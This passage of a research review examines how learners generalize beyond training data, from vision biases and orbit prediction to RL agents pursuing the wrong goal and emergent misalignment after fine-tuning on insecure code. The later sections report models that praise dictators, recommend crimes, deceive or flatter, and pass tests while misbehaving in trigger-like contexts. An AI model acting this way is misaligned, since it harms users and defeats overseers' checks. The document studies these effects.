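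A year later, the first student has done better than the story suggests. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, describes how quickly models improved at mathematics. In 2023, they could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025, they reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In 2026, they settled hundreds of important open questions, including an old conjecture about how many pairs of points can lie exactly one unit apart. That autumn, an OpenAI system took 88 hours to solve one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize.

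Nobody can memorize the answer to an open problem, so these results refute the strong claim that a learner that needs enormous amounts of data can only repeat that data. They also count against the idea that such a model can't build on its own new conclusions, since a long proof usually depends on intermediate steps that aren't in any textbook.

These results don't refute Sutskever's comparison, which was about how much a learner gets from a given amount of practice. Nobody has shown that a model could do this mathematics after reading as little as a mathematician reads. The ability also hasn't spread evenly to other work. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel, a podcaster, calls GPT-6 a narrow intelligence that can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't edit his videos.

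Wide training can substitute for efficient learning in at least two ways. The first is by covering many fields. Patel attributes the mathematical results to great persistence and a superhuman ability to connect ideas from neighbouring fields. A problem unlike anything a specialist has seen may lie between several things in a model's training data. Many open problems may be like the even divisors in Bencomo and colleagues' experiments, which lay between the odd divisors the networks were trained on.

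The other is checking. Suppose each of a model's attempts at a proof has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of success. In 5,000 attempts, the model has a 99% chance of producing at least one valid proof, and a reliable checker will find it. A new theorem can therefore be the best of many attempts, while a person who relies on a model for an unfamiliar task usually gets only one attempt. Success in mathematics is better evidence of what a model can achieve than of what it will typically do in a new situation.

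Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord as saying there is very little evidence that AI systems can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematical enquiry. Patel answers that they solved a Millennium Prize problem without those abilities. Both claims can be true. Inventing linear algebra would be a harder test of generalization than proving a theorem with it, for much the same reason that Byrnes wants to remove linear algebra from a model's training data.

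Research on pretraining also suggests that much of the progress in AI models has come from data. Patel describes a study with Jerry Han, a Princeton student, that compared public datasets and architectures from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress than better architectures did, mainly because researchers had improved at filtering text and generating artificial text. A model does learn more from each token of a well-filtered dataset, but that improvement comes from the text rather than from how the model learns.

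Mathematics was nevertheless one of the main reasons Patel changed his forecast. Earlier in 2026 he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. By November he expected AI as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. He argues that AI research resembles the mathematics models are good at, because researchers can measure whether a new training method works. Models that need enormous amounts of data might then discover a method that needs much less, so his forecast does not depend on models already being efficient learners.

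Others expect this to take longer. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Ege Erdil gives a median date of 2040 for full automation, though he expects AI to be able to beat any game on the Steam store by the end of 2027. Patel lists how quickly people master unfamiliar games as a key remaining difference from machines, which makes games a useful test. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 have already weakened that claim for small turn-based puzzles. Patel also suggests a test closer to Sutskever's argument, which is to train a model only on text written before 1700 and see how quickly it can work out general relativity.

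## Whether inductive bias decides behaviour outside the training data

Photographs rarely show a cat's outline without a cat's fur, so a network that names animals by shape and one that names them by texture can give the same answers on every training picture. Suppose there are 16 kinds of object, each with its own shape and texture. These can combine in 256 ways, but ordinary photographs contain only the 16 combinations in which shape and texture match. The two rules agree on those 16 and disagree on the other 240. Testing the networks on more ordinary photographs would not reveal which rule each one follows, because both would answer correctly.

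A cue-conflict test uses some of the other 240 combinations. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018) put the texture of elephant skin on a photograph of a cat. Most people would call the result a cat. ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 64%, and neither of its next two guesses was a cat. When the researchers trained the same architecture on altered images whose texture no longer matched the object, it learned to classify by shape.

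This is good evidence for step 3 of the argument, because the architecture could express either rule. The network's inductive bias favoured texture when it was trained on ordinary photographs, but the data in the altered images ruled texture out. But real photographs may do more to determine the rule than my 16 matched combinations do. If more of them show fur than show a complete outline, some of the preference for texture came from the data.

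### How far to trust the shape score

Researchers usually summarize a cue-conflict test in one number:

shape bias = n_shape / (n_shape + n_texture)

Here n_shape and n_texture are the numbers of images that a model classifies correctly by shape and by texture. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that networks like ResNet-50 typically choose the texture 70 to 80% of the time, which gives a shape bias of 20 to 30%.

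*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found several faults in this score. Many of the 1,280 images in the standard test are hard to recognize even for people. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, people's answers agreed at 0.73 for the shapes but only 0.29 for the textures. The score also ignores answers that match neither cue, so a model that identifies 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that identifies 80% and 20%.

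Measured shape bias also depends on which answers the networks are allowed to give. The standard test considers only a few categories. With that restriction, the convolutional networks that Kim and colleagues tested identified 20% of shapes and 30% of textures on average. When the same networks could give any of their usual answers for the same images, they identified 4% of shapes and 21% of textures. The shape bias calculated from these averages falls from 40% to 16%.

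In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, removing the misleading texture from the background raised the scores of ordinary networks about as much as training on altered images had.

Kim and colleagues propose a replacement that shows shapes and textures in separate, clearer images. It better measures which cues a model can use. But it does not put the cues in conflict, so it is less direct evidence of how a model would choose between them.

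In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) also avoided conflicting cues, by suppressing shape, texture or colour and measuring how much performance fell. They found that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, which would include details such as the outline of an ear. This need not contradict the elephant-skinned cat result, because a network could use local outlines in ordinary photographs and still follow texture when an altered image obscures them.

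Newer models differ in how much they rely on shape or texture. Modern architectures and training methods reduced the reliance on local shape that Burgert and colleagues measured. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) reports that generative models, which learn what images look like as well as how to label them, lean much more towards shape than traditional convolutional networks do, though the results vary a lot between kinds of object. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (October 2026) still found that standard image models mostly relied on texture, for example when a car had the texture of a keyboard. Adding guidance from language during training shifted them markedly towards shape. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reports a similar shift from training modelled on how human vision develops.

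The subject matter also affects which cue a model uses. Burgert and colleagues found that models for everyday images relied most on shape, models for medical images on colour, and models for satellite and aerial images more on texture. A preference for texture is therefore not a fixed property of machines, though step 4 of the argument could be read as implying that it is.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's laws

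Patel proposed testing whether a model could work out general relativity from old texts, and researchers have run a smaller test of this kind. "Planets move in ellipses" and "the star pulls on the planet" make the same predictions for one planet orbiting one star, but different predictions when a second star passes nearby. A model trained on orbits could learn either the ellipse rule, which Kepler found, or the force rule, which Newton found later.

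In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, even in systems it had not seen. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, which Newton's law makes proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r the distance between them.

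The model's predictions were poor. Given its answers for five samples of solar systems, a program that searches for the best-fitting formula found a different formula for each sample. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. The same program recovered Newton's law every time from the predictions of a simple method that was given the true masses, positions and velocities.

That comparison gave the simple method much of the solution, whereas the transformer had to work out the masses and velocities itself. The odd formulas also don't prove that the network contains five odd laws, because a formula search will return something strange whenever the answers follow no simple law. But the experiment does show that predicting orbits almost perfectly had not led the model to extrapolate according to Newton's laws.

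### A probe for inductive bias

The force experiment tests one quantity. Vafa and colleagues also devised a more general test, the inductive bias probe, which is easiest to follow in the board game Othello. Different sequences of moves can lead to the same board. If a model trained on lists of moves has learned to think in terms of boards, it should treat those sequences alike when it learns something new. The probe works like this:

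1. Give every board a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Train the model briefly on 100 labelled games or parts of games.
3. Record the labels it predicts for other sequences of moves.
4. Repeat with new random labels, 100 times in all.

A random label has no right answer outside the examples, so the probe measures consistency instead of accuracy. If m(x) is the model's prediction for sequence x, the two scores are

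R = P(m(x) = m(x′) | same board)

D = 1 − P(m(x) = m(x′) | different boards)

R is high if the model treats equivalent sequences alike, and D is high if it can distinguish different boards. A model needs high scores on both, because one that always output 0 would have a perfect R. The researchers rescale the scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is what an uninformative model would get.

A transformer trained on 20 million games almost always chose a legal move, but it scored only 0.70 for R and 0.62 for D. It was especially likely to confuse different boards that allowed the same next moves, and its D score for those was 0.46. This makes sense, because it was trained to predict the next move, which doesn't require telling those boards apart.

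Despite the low scores, the training did help with a new task. The trained transformer correctly identified which colour had more pieces on the board 96% of the time, compared with 75% for one that started from random weights. The trained model had learned a lot about boards but didn't consistently base its generalizations on them.

Vafa and colleagues also gave three language models from 2025 a planet's path and 10 of its 450 force values, without telling them that the values were forces. The models' predictions for the rest were mostly poor. Newton's law surely appeared many times in their training data, so part of the difficulty was recognizing that it applied. The test was small, and the models are now several generations old.

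### Which assumptions lead to Newton

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026), a reply from Stanford, traces the failure to particular design choices. The transformer received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens, and the encoding did not indicate that neighbouring tokens stood for neighbouring places. The paper shows that the transformer never learned a good map of space, so it could not calculate distances or forces.

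More data helped, but inefficiently. In a simpler one-dimensional test, Liu and colleagues found that the error in the learned map grew with the number of tokens to the power 1.33 and shrank with the amount of data to the power 1.15. A model with 16 times as many tokens would need 16^(1.33/1.15), or about 25, times as much data to learn an equally good map. At larger scales, adding data helped less.

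They then gave transformers the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added a little noise during training, so that small errors would not build up. What the network learned now depended on how many past positions it could see. The table shows how well a simple linear readout could recover two kinds of quantity from the network's internal activity, where 1 is perfect:

| Past positions visible | Force on the planet | Shape of the ellipse |
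|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

Two positions are enough to estimate a planet's velocity, and Newton's law then gives its later positions. With 100 positions, a network can instead fit an ellipse and continue it. The network given 100 positions made better long-range predictions, because fitting a whole curve is less sensitive to noise. Selecting for accuracy would therefore have favoured the network whose method was closer to Kepler's.

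This is unusually clear evidence that a very general assumption can determine which of two good explanations a network adopts. However, the researchers knew that two positions were enough because they already knew the physics. They also did not test the networks on cases where Kepler's and Newton's laws make different predictions. They describe the idea that the Newtonian network would generalize better as speculation.

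### Practice at combining words

A child who learns to skip can immediately understand "skip backwards". Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that neural networks could not explain this ability to recombine known parts, which they called systematicity.

Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, tried to produce systematic generalization by training a small transformer on 100,000 invented languages, each with its own words and rules. In the test language, "dax" might mean a red circle and "dax fep" three red circles. The network and 25 people had to work out longer instructions from 14 examples. People were right 81% of the time, and the network was right 82% of the time when it sampled its answers. The best version of the network was always right when it gave its most probable answer. GPT-4, then a leading language model,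 got 58%, according to Scientific American's *New Training Method Helps AI Generalize like People Do*.

Another of their experiments is a purer test of inductive bias because it gave people no examples. People had to guess what phrases such as "fep fep" and "fep wif" meant, and 17 of 29 followed the same three habits. They matched each word to one circle, kept the circles in the order of the words, and gave different phrases different meanings. When Lake and Baroni trained the network on people's answers, it reproduced the most common human pattern 65% of the time. So a network can learn human preferences among possible meanings by imitation, at least in a task it was trained on.

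On an established benchmark, practice reduced the model's error rate for using a newly learned verb in combinations from 99% to 0.2%. But the model did much worse on tasks beyond that practice. Its error rate was 100% for outputs longer than those in training and for some new sentence structures.

*Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) argued that the network was unreliable even at combining what it knew. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, support this with results on 100 new instructions in the test language. Across different assignments of words to colours, the network always got 51 instructions right and always got 25 wrong. On one instruction, its accuracy was 62% if the new word meant green and 16% if it meant yellow, though the colour should have made no difference.

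The model's training had included rules that repeated something two to eight times, and it could not learn to repeat something once or nine times. When Goodale and Mascarenhas trained another version without any rules of length four, it could not reliably learn to repeat something four times either. They expect people would have no trouble with this, which seems very likely, but they did not test any people.

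The method does work outside language. *Compositional-ARC* (Mondorf, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used grid puzzles in which an object's colour, shape and neighbour each caused a change, such as a rotation or a move. The solver saw these changes singly and in pairs, then had to combine all three. A small network trained on many such puzzles solved 78%, while GPT-4o, o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash each solved under 3%. A larger model already specialized in grid puzzles improved from under 1% to 78% after brief extra training on the examples in the test puzzles. The three general models are old, and GPT-6 Astra's ability to work out unfamiliar games suggests a current model would do far better.

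Neural networks that practise on many tasks can also develop human learning patterns that nobody trained them to have. In *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning*, such networks, like people, learned rules better when related examples were grouped together than when they were mixed.

### Similarity as people see it

In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) changed the biases of trained image models. Before the change, one model represented lizards as close to plants and fruits with similar colours, textures or backgrounds, whereas people would group lizards with other animals.

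The researchers started with a dataset in which people picked the odd one out of three pictures. They adjusted a large image model to predict these choices, used it to generate many artificial judgements about other pictures, and trained several other models on those judgements. Before this training, these models agreed with people's majority choice on questions about broad categories 36 to 57% of the time, where guessing would give 33%. Afterwards, they agreed 66 to 69% of the time. People agreed with one another 62% of the time.

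The models also became more accurate on unfamiliar data:

- Learning a category from a single labelled picture improved in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset.
- Accuracy rose for every model on tests where the new pictures came from different subgroups than the training pictures, as if a model had learned "dog" from some breeds and then met others.
- Accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points on natural photographs chosen because models tend to get them wrong.

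Each model kept its architecture, so this is fairly direct evidence that changing a bias can change accuracy outside the training data. The gain may not come entirely from human judgements, because the models could also have learned other things from the large model that generated the artificial judgements. The correct answers in these tests are also human categories, which gives a model that groups things as people do an advantage it might not have in, say, classifying proteins.

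### Where people generalize badly

Human biases are often wrong. *How Can We Characterize Human Generalization* (Thalmann and Schulz, 2025) describes an experiment in which rats outdid people. People and rats learned to sort pictures into two categories. In one version, a single feature determined the category, while the other required weighing two features together. People and rats learned both versions equally well. With new pictures, the rats did about as well in both versions, but people did much worse in the one with two features.

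People seem to have looked for a simple rule where there wasn't one. In a similar study, about a third of participants used a simple rule even though it clearly didn't fit the categories. People also learn straight-line relationships faster than curved ones, and often treat a curve as a straight line. If the important feature changes partway through a task, they find it hard to stop attending to the old one.

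Human practice often fails to transfer too. People who train on a memory task can improve greatly at it without getting any better at a very similar one. The network that could repeat a colour eight times but not nine failed in a similar way, though at a much simpler task.

The same preference for simple rules helps when the world is simple. In an experiment that Thalmann and Schulz describe, people learned one pattern of rewards that rose steadily and another that went up and down. They then predicted the sum of the two remarkably well on the first attempt. A machine with human biases would probably share both the success and the failures, so making a machine human-like is a different goal from making it correct.

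### Whether scale makes bias irrelevant

Most of these experiments used small networks or models that are now old. A leading model has been trained on far more combinations of features, so perhaps there are few cases left where several rules fit its training data equally well and its inductive bias decides between them.

Broader data helps, partly by making new cases familiar. Lake and Baroni conclude that their method works when a new task resembles the training tasks, and a developer can widen the range of those tasks. Broader data can also remove ambiguity. If one photograph in a million shows a familiar shape with the wrong texture, a million photographs contain about one such example and a billion contain about a thousand. A thousand may be enough to teach a network whether to rely on shape or texture, though the network might instead memorize them as exceptions.

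But if no photograph contains the conflict, a billion photographs are no more useful than a million. Likewise, observing more orbits of one planet around one star wouldn't show what happens when a second star arrives. Collecting data on every combination of features is also impractical, so the learner's bias has to determine what it does in the cases that are missing. Thirty yes-or-no features can combine in about a billion ways, and each extra feature doubles that number, so doubling the data keeps up with only one more feature.

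Training on a wide range of data doesn't automatically make that bias human either. Muttenthaler and colleagues gave their picture test to Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had learned from text as well as images. Both matched people's judgements about as well as the better ordinary image models, or slightly better, but much less well than the models trained on human similarity judgements. Newer models may have narrowed this gap.

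Few people can check whether a supposedly new case was in a current model's training data, so it is hard to know how often the model has to rely on its inductive bias. Thalmann and Schulz recommend testing both people and machines on unfamiliar tasks from several domains. The games in ARC-AGI-3, at which GPT-6 Astra did very well, come close to this, but they let a player who guesses a rule wrongly try again, which may not be possible with an ambiguous picture or instruction.

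## Which goals trained agents pursue in new situations

An image classifier that relies on the wrong cue only gives a wrong answer, but an agent that does so keeps acting, and its skill at getting past obstacles helps it reach the wrong place.

### The coin at the end of the level

In the video game CoinRun, a character dodges enemies and jumps over obstacles to collect a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, and rewarded it only for collecting the coin. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

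During training, the agent received the same reward whether it pursued "get the coin" or "go right". Langosco and colleagues suggest that an agent tends to learn whichever goal is easier, either because its network is biased toward the relevant features or because that goal gives more frequent feedback, much as people care more about food than about having many descendants.

The problem would not have been visible from the agent's score alone, because an agent that ignores the coin often runs into it anyway. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, reports that an agent trained in this way on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13% of its test levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.50%, and the trained agent may have done slightly better because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

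The 100,000 levels varied in many ways, but the coin's position did not. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's pursuit of it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough for an agent to pursue coins anywhere.

An agent can learn the wrong goal even when that goal only partly matches the intended one in training. In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, agents collected keys to open chests and were rewarded only for opening chests. Training had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In tests with twice as many keys as chests, the agents often collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, which only delayed their reward.

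### Colour, shape and luck

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then had it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time, which looks like a preference for colour over shape. Brown and Young found the opposite preference, although both teams used convolutional networks.

In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) investigated why agents trained to reach a yellow line in a maze game later preferred a yellow gem to a red line. One flaw in the earlier setup was that the game shrank each image before the agent saw it, which made lines invisible about half the time and gems only about a fifth of the time. They fixed this and trained over 1,000 agents in smaller mazes. Most agents trained on a yellow line still preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but many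 preferred a green line to the yellow gem.

The way a computer stores colour explains this. The network receives each picture as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, and yellow appears in both the red and the green grids. An agent that has learned to use only the green grid can't tell a green line from a yellow one, and can't detect a pure red line on a black background. It will therefore seem to choose by shape in one test and by colour in the other. With black backgrounds, about as many agents preferred a red line to a green one as preferred green to red, although the agents differed only in their random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the training levels.

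Among 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. A developer who trains a large model once can't tell whether that model is typical of what the training produces.

### Choices between 276 pairs of objects

Brown and Young tested each agent on many more choices. Their 12 training goals were crosses, pluses, diamonds and rings, each in red, blue or black. An agent learned to reach one of these objects in randomly generated mazes, earning 1 point for reaching it and losing 0.1 for every other step. Twelve agents had one stage of training, and 96 went on to a second stage, which could have a different goal. The tests added a new colour and two new shapes, making 24 objects, and each agent faced all 276 possible pairs 100 times.

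Training had left most of these choices open, so they might have been erratic. To find out, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, in the same way that chess ratings score players:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400))

V_A and V_B are the two scores. Scores like these can't describe an agent that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Brown and Young fitted the scores to three-quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. The scores identified the more popular object in 89.73% of the held-out pairs that weren't near-ties.

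This means the agents' choices were consistent, but consistency is weaker evidence of a goal than it may seem. A moth that always flies to the brighter of two lamps is also consistent, but we wouldn't usually say it wants brightness.

Agents usually preferred shape to colour, but this depended on the particular shape. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and was only weakly drawn to diamonds. Crosses attracted agents more than any other feature. Black attracted them least, perhaps because the maze walls were also black.

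After training on a blue diamond and then on a red cross, an agent still strongly preferred diamonds and blue objects. When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature, and the agent learned little about the new feature. Psychologists call a similar effect in animals "blocking". A rat that already expects food when a light comes on learns little about a tone that later accompanies the light.

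### Predicting an agent's preferences from its training

Brown and Young then tried to predict these preferences from the training goals alone. Their method, latent policy gradients, replaces the network's 4.8 million weights with ten numbers, w, and simulates how training would change them. An object's value to the agent is

v = φ · Sw

where φ is a list with a 1 for the object's colour, a 1 for its shape and 0 for everything else. S is a table of numbers, the same for every agent, that determines how easily the agent learns about each feature and how much learning about one feature affects another. The simulation works like this:

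1. Start every agent with the same w.
2. Calculate the value v of the training goal, and from it the probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−v)) that the agent goes to the goal.
3. Change w step by step to increase p + τh(p), where h(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p). The second term is largest when p is one half, so it stops the simulated agent from becoming perfectly reliable.
4. If there is a second training goal, keep the current w and repeat with that goal.
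5. Predict the agent's choices between new objects from their values. The probability of reaching each object is proportional to e^v, with a value of 0 for reaching neither.

Each change to w in step 3 is proportional to

(1 − τv) p(1 − p) Sᵀφ

where Sᵀ is S with its rows and columns swapped. The changes stop when v reaches 1/τ. Brown and Young's fitted τ is 0.698, so training ends when the goal has a value of 1.43 and the simulated agent reaches it 81% of the time. Putting the rest of their fitted numbers into the formulas gives these values:

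| Training goals | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | −0.19 | 1.63 | −0.75 |
| Red diamond | 0.67 | −0.71 | 0.76 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.15 | 0.28 | 0.71 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.13 | 1.30 | 0.30 |

In every row, the values of the last goal's colour and shape add up to 1.43. In the third row, red was already valuable when training on red crosses began, so the goal started closer to its final value and crosses gained less. The model predicts that this agent would choose a blue diamond over a blue cross, even though its most recent training rewarded crosses. If the training order were reversed, it would choose the cross.

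The whole model has 57 fitted numbers for 298 agents, including 190 that trained with an unrewarded object in some of their mazes. Brown and Young measured its errors in two kinds of prediction, where lower is better:

| Model | Agents left out of the fitting | Two-stage agents, after fitting only to one-stage agents |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.153 | 0.185 |
| Ignoring the order of the stages | 0.155 | 0.202 |
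| Ignoring all but the last stage | 0.207 | 0.264 |
| Equal probability for every outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 |

The second column of results is more impressive because the model predicted the effects of a second stage without any data from one. Its predictions could still improve, since scores fitted directly to each agent's choices had an error of 0.092. The model identified the preferred object in 79% or 88% of pairs for agents it was fitted to, depending on how Brown and Young treated trials where the agent reached neither object.

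The model also helps separate the effects of training history from the effects of what the agents have in common. History matters, because ignoring the first stage of training raised the error by about a third. The order of the stages made little difference on average, but it mattered when the goals shared a feature.

S reflects the bias of the architecture, the training algorithm, and how the objects look on a coarse grid of pixels. Separating these would require training different networks on the same pictures, but Brown and Young used only one network design. They also trained each agent with a single random seed, so some of the remaining error may be random variation between seeds, which Ramanauskas and Şimşek also found.

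### Choosing levels that expose the wrong goal

Developers can also prevent ties from arising, without changing the agent's priors. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) describes a mouse that searches a maze for cheese. Suppose the cheese is in the top-left corner in 99% of training levels and finding it is worth at most 1 point. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses no more than 0.01 points on average. Training that tolerates an error of that size may never correct the habit.

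The alternative is to judge the mouse by its worst level. Its regret in a level is how far it falls short of the best possible result:

G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

π is the agent's way of acting, θ is the level, V is the expected reward, and the maximum is over every way of acting π′. A second program, the adversary, searches for levels with high regret, and the mouse trains on those. A mouse that ignores cheese has high regret whenever the cheese is somewhere else, even if such levels are rare. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that if an agent's worst regret is within ε of the minimum, its average reward on any mix of those levels is within ε of the best possible.

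In tests on three games, agents given ordinary training pursued the wrong goal in two of them until about 10% of training levels distinguished it from the right one. In the third game, 1% was enough. Training with the best adversary prevented the error in all three games, even when only one level in 100,000 distinguished the goals. But that adversary could calculate the best possible score for each level, which is rarely possible outside small games. In the game with keys and chests, agents trained with an adversary that had to estimate the best score did worse than those given ordinary training.

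The method also needs a way to produce unusual levels and a correct reward in them. If no training level separated the two goals, the adversary helped only when it could edit levels to create ones that did. In a maze, where only the positions of the cheese and walls vary, it can find a level that exposes a wrong goal. It's much harder to say what the equivalent would be for a language model that answers any question.

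### When bad code leads to bad advice

Pretraining acts as a prior for whatever a language model learns later. This is easiest to see when developers fine-tune a model (train it further on a smaller set of examples) and the examples don't determine how it should behave in other situations.

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, recounts the best-known case. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. Afterwards the model sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes in reply to questions unrelated to code, a phenomenon the researchers called emergent misalignment. The model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on a broader set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when the researchers presented the same flawed code as material for a security course.

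Training was ambiguous for the model trained on insecure code, as it was for the CoinRun agent. The model's examples contain only code and fit both "write insecure code" and "be harmful", so something other than the examples must determine how it answers a question about dictators. This isn't quite goal misgeneralization, because the CoinRun agent behaved well in training, while this model learned to do something harmful and then did other harmful things. A few nasty answers also don't show that the model was pursuing a goal.

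One explanation is that the model already represents different characters, or personas, and that fine-tuning strengthens a bad one. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) found that such training amplified internal features related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation. Strengthening single features in well-behaved models produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. When the researchers searched a million web documents for text connected with these features, they found recurring stories about villains and domination.

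Nadaf looked for the persona before any harmful training. An ordinary model read the same text twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after an instruction calling them cautious. The difference in its internal activity between the two readings formed a similar pattern across four unrelated subjects. Removing this pattern throughout fine-tuning on harmful examples reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random pattern of the same size had no effect. Adding the pattern to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

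This is good evidence that fine-tuning uses something already in the model. But removing the pattern also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so the experiment doesn't explain why what the model learns spreads to other situations. Nadaf studied a single model, which had already been trained as an assistant, so the pattern may not come from pretraining.

Nadaf also found that the same amount of bad data caused more general misalignment when it covered four subjects instead of one, which comes closer to explaining the spread. This result makes sense if the model treats its examples as evidence about the person who wrote them. Someone who gives dangerous medical advice may just be ignorant of medicine, but someone who also gives dangerous advice about money and sport is probably reckless in general.

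### How far the misalignment spreads

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute the persona explanation. They measured how close each test question was to the harmful training examples in the original model's internal representations. The closer it was, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. Models simply told to play an evil character showed no such pattern. Training examples written as code were also, on average, about half as effective as examples with the same content written as advice.

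These results are evidence against the idea that the model becomes a villain in every situation. They are compatible with a weaker persona account, in which fine-tuning strengthens a bad persona mainly for questions like those in training. The correlation may be stronger than it would be for individual questions, because Li and colleagues grouped questions at similar distances and averaged their scores. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) predicted scores for individual questions from the model's internal activity before fine-tuning, and explained 20 to 50% of the variation.

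Training may also make a model broadly harmful more easily than narrowly harmful. Zhang and colleagues cite measurements by Soligo and colleagues in which the general solution was more efficient and stable than the narrow one. In their own experiments, they varied how the learning rate changed during training to look for a solution that fitted the harmful examples equally well with less general harm, but didn't find one. In most cases, the better a model fitted the narrow data, the worse it behaved elsewhere.

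Other work suggests the effect is less like a stable change of character. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that fine-tuning also damages a model's ability to represent different characters, and found that the model's answers to rating questions moved towards the extremes. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to correct misaligned models almost immediately, but this was largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. Without that difference, the models could become misaligned and recover repeatedly.

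In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) consider it an open question why the lesson spreads, because researchers have tested each explanation on different models and data. They fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets in the same way and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and discrimination. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could differ widely in which of these behaviours they showed.

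Domingues and colleagues report that existing remedies reduce the effect without removing it, and that some leave a model that passes the usual tests but misbehaves when a prompt resembles its harmful training. Adding good examples from other subjects should leave only one of the two original rules fitting the data, much as moving the coin did in CoinRun, but such a model has learned a third rule that also fits all the data, which is to behave badly only in certain contexts.

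### Whether honesty can be an inductive bias

Some researchers prefer the term "generalization propensities" to "inductive bias" when they discuss traits such as honesty or a tendency to scheme, because they associate "inductive bias" with low-level preferences such as those built into convolutional networks. To measure a propensity, a researcher gives a model narrow training that several policies would satisfy, then tests which trait the model shows in other situations.

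A tendency to become honest rather than merely agreeable, when both fit the training data equally well, is an inductive bias under the broad definition. The objection is that this label explains very little. A convolutional network's bias follows from a design that anyone can inspect, but nobody can point to the part of a transformer's design that favours honesty. The varied results of Domingues and colleagues also suggest that "honesty" may cover several tendencies that training can change separately.

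The term still seems useful for stating the problem, as long as nobody mistakes it for the cause. Brown and Young's table S falls between stating a problem and explaining its cause. It describes a bias towards crosses without referring to individual weights, and its predictions can be tested, but no comparable description exists for honesty.

### When a simpler, worse solution wins

The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory, which offers a measure of simplicity that could in principle apply to honesty as well as to crosses. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) use the theory to argue that a model can learn the wrong behaviour even when its training data favour the right one.

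The theory considers all the settings of a network's weights near a given solution. For a Bayesian learner with n examples, the total weight Z of that region of settings is approximately

−ln Z = nℓ + λ ln n

where ℓ is the solution's average loss and λ is its local learning coefficient. A solution has a low λ if many nearby settings work almost as well. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), this is what "simpler" means in the theory, and it has nothing to do with having fewer parameters.

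The learner prefers the region with the larger Z. Suppose a simple solution has a loss that is higher by Δℓ and a coefficient that is lower by Δλ. The learner prefers it for as long as

n / ln n < Δλ / Δℓ

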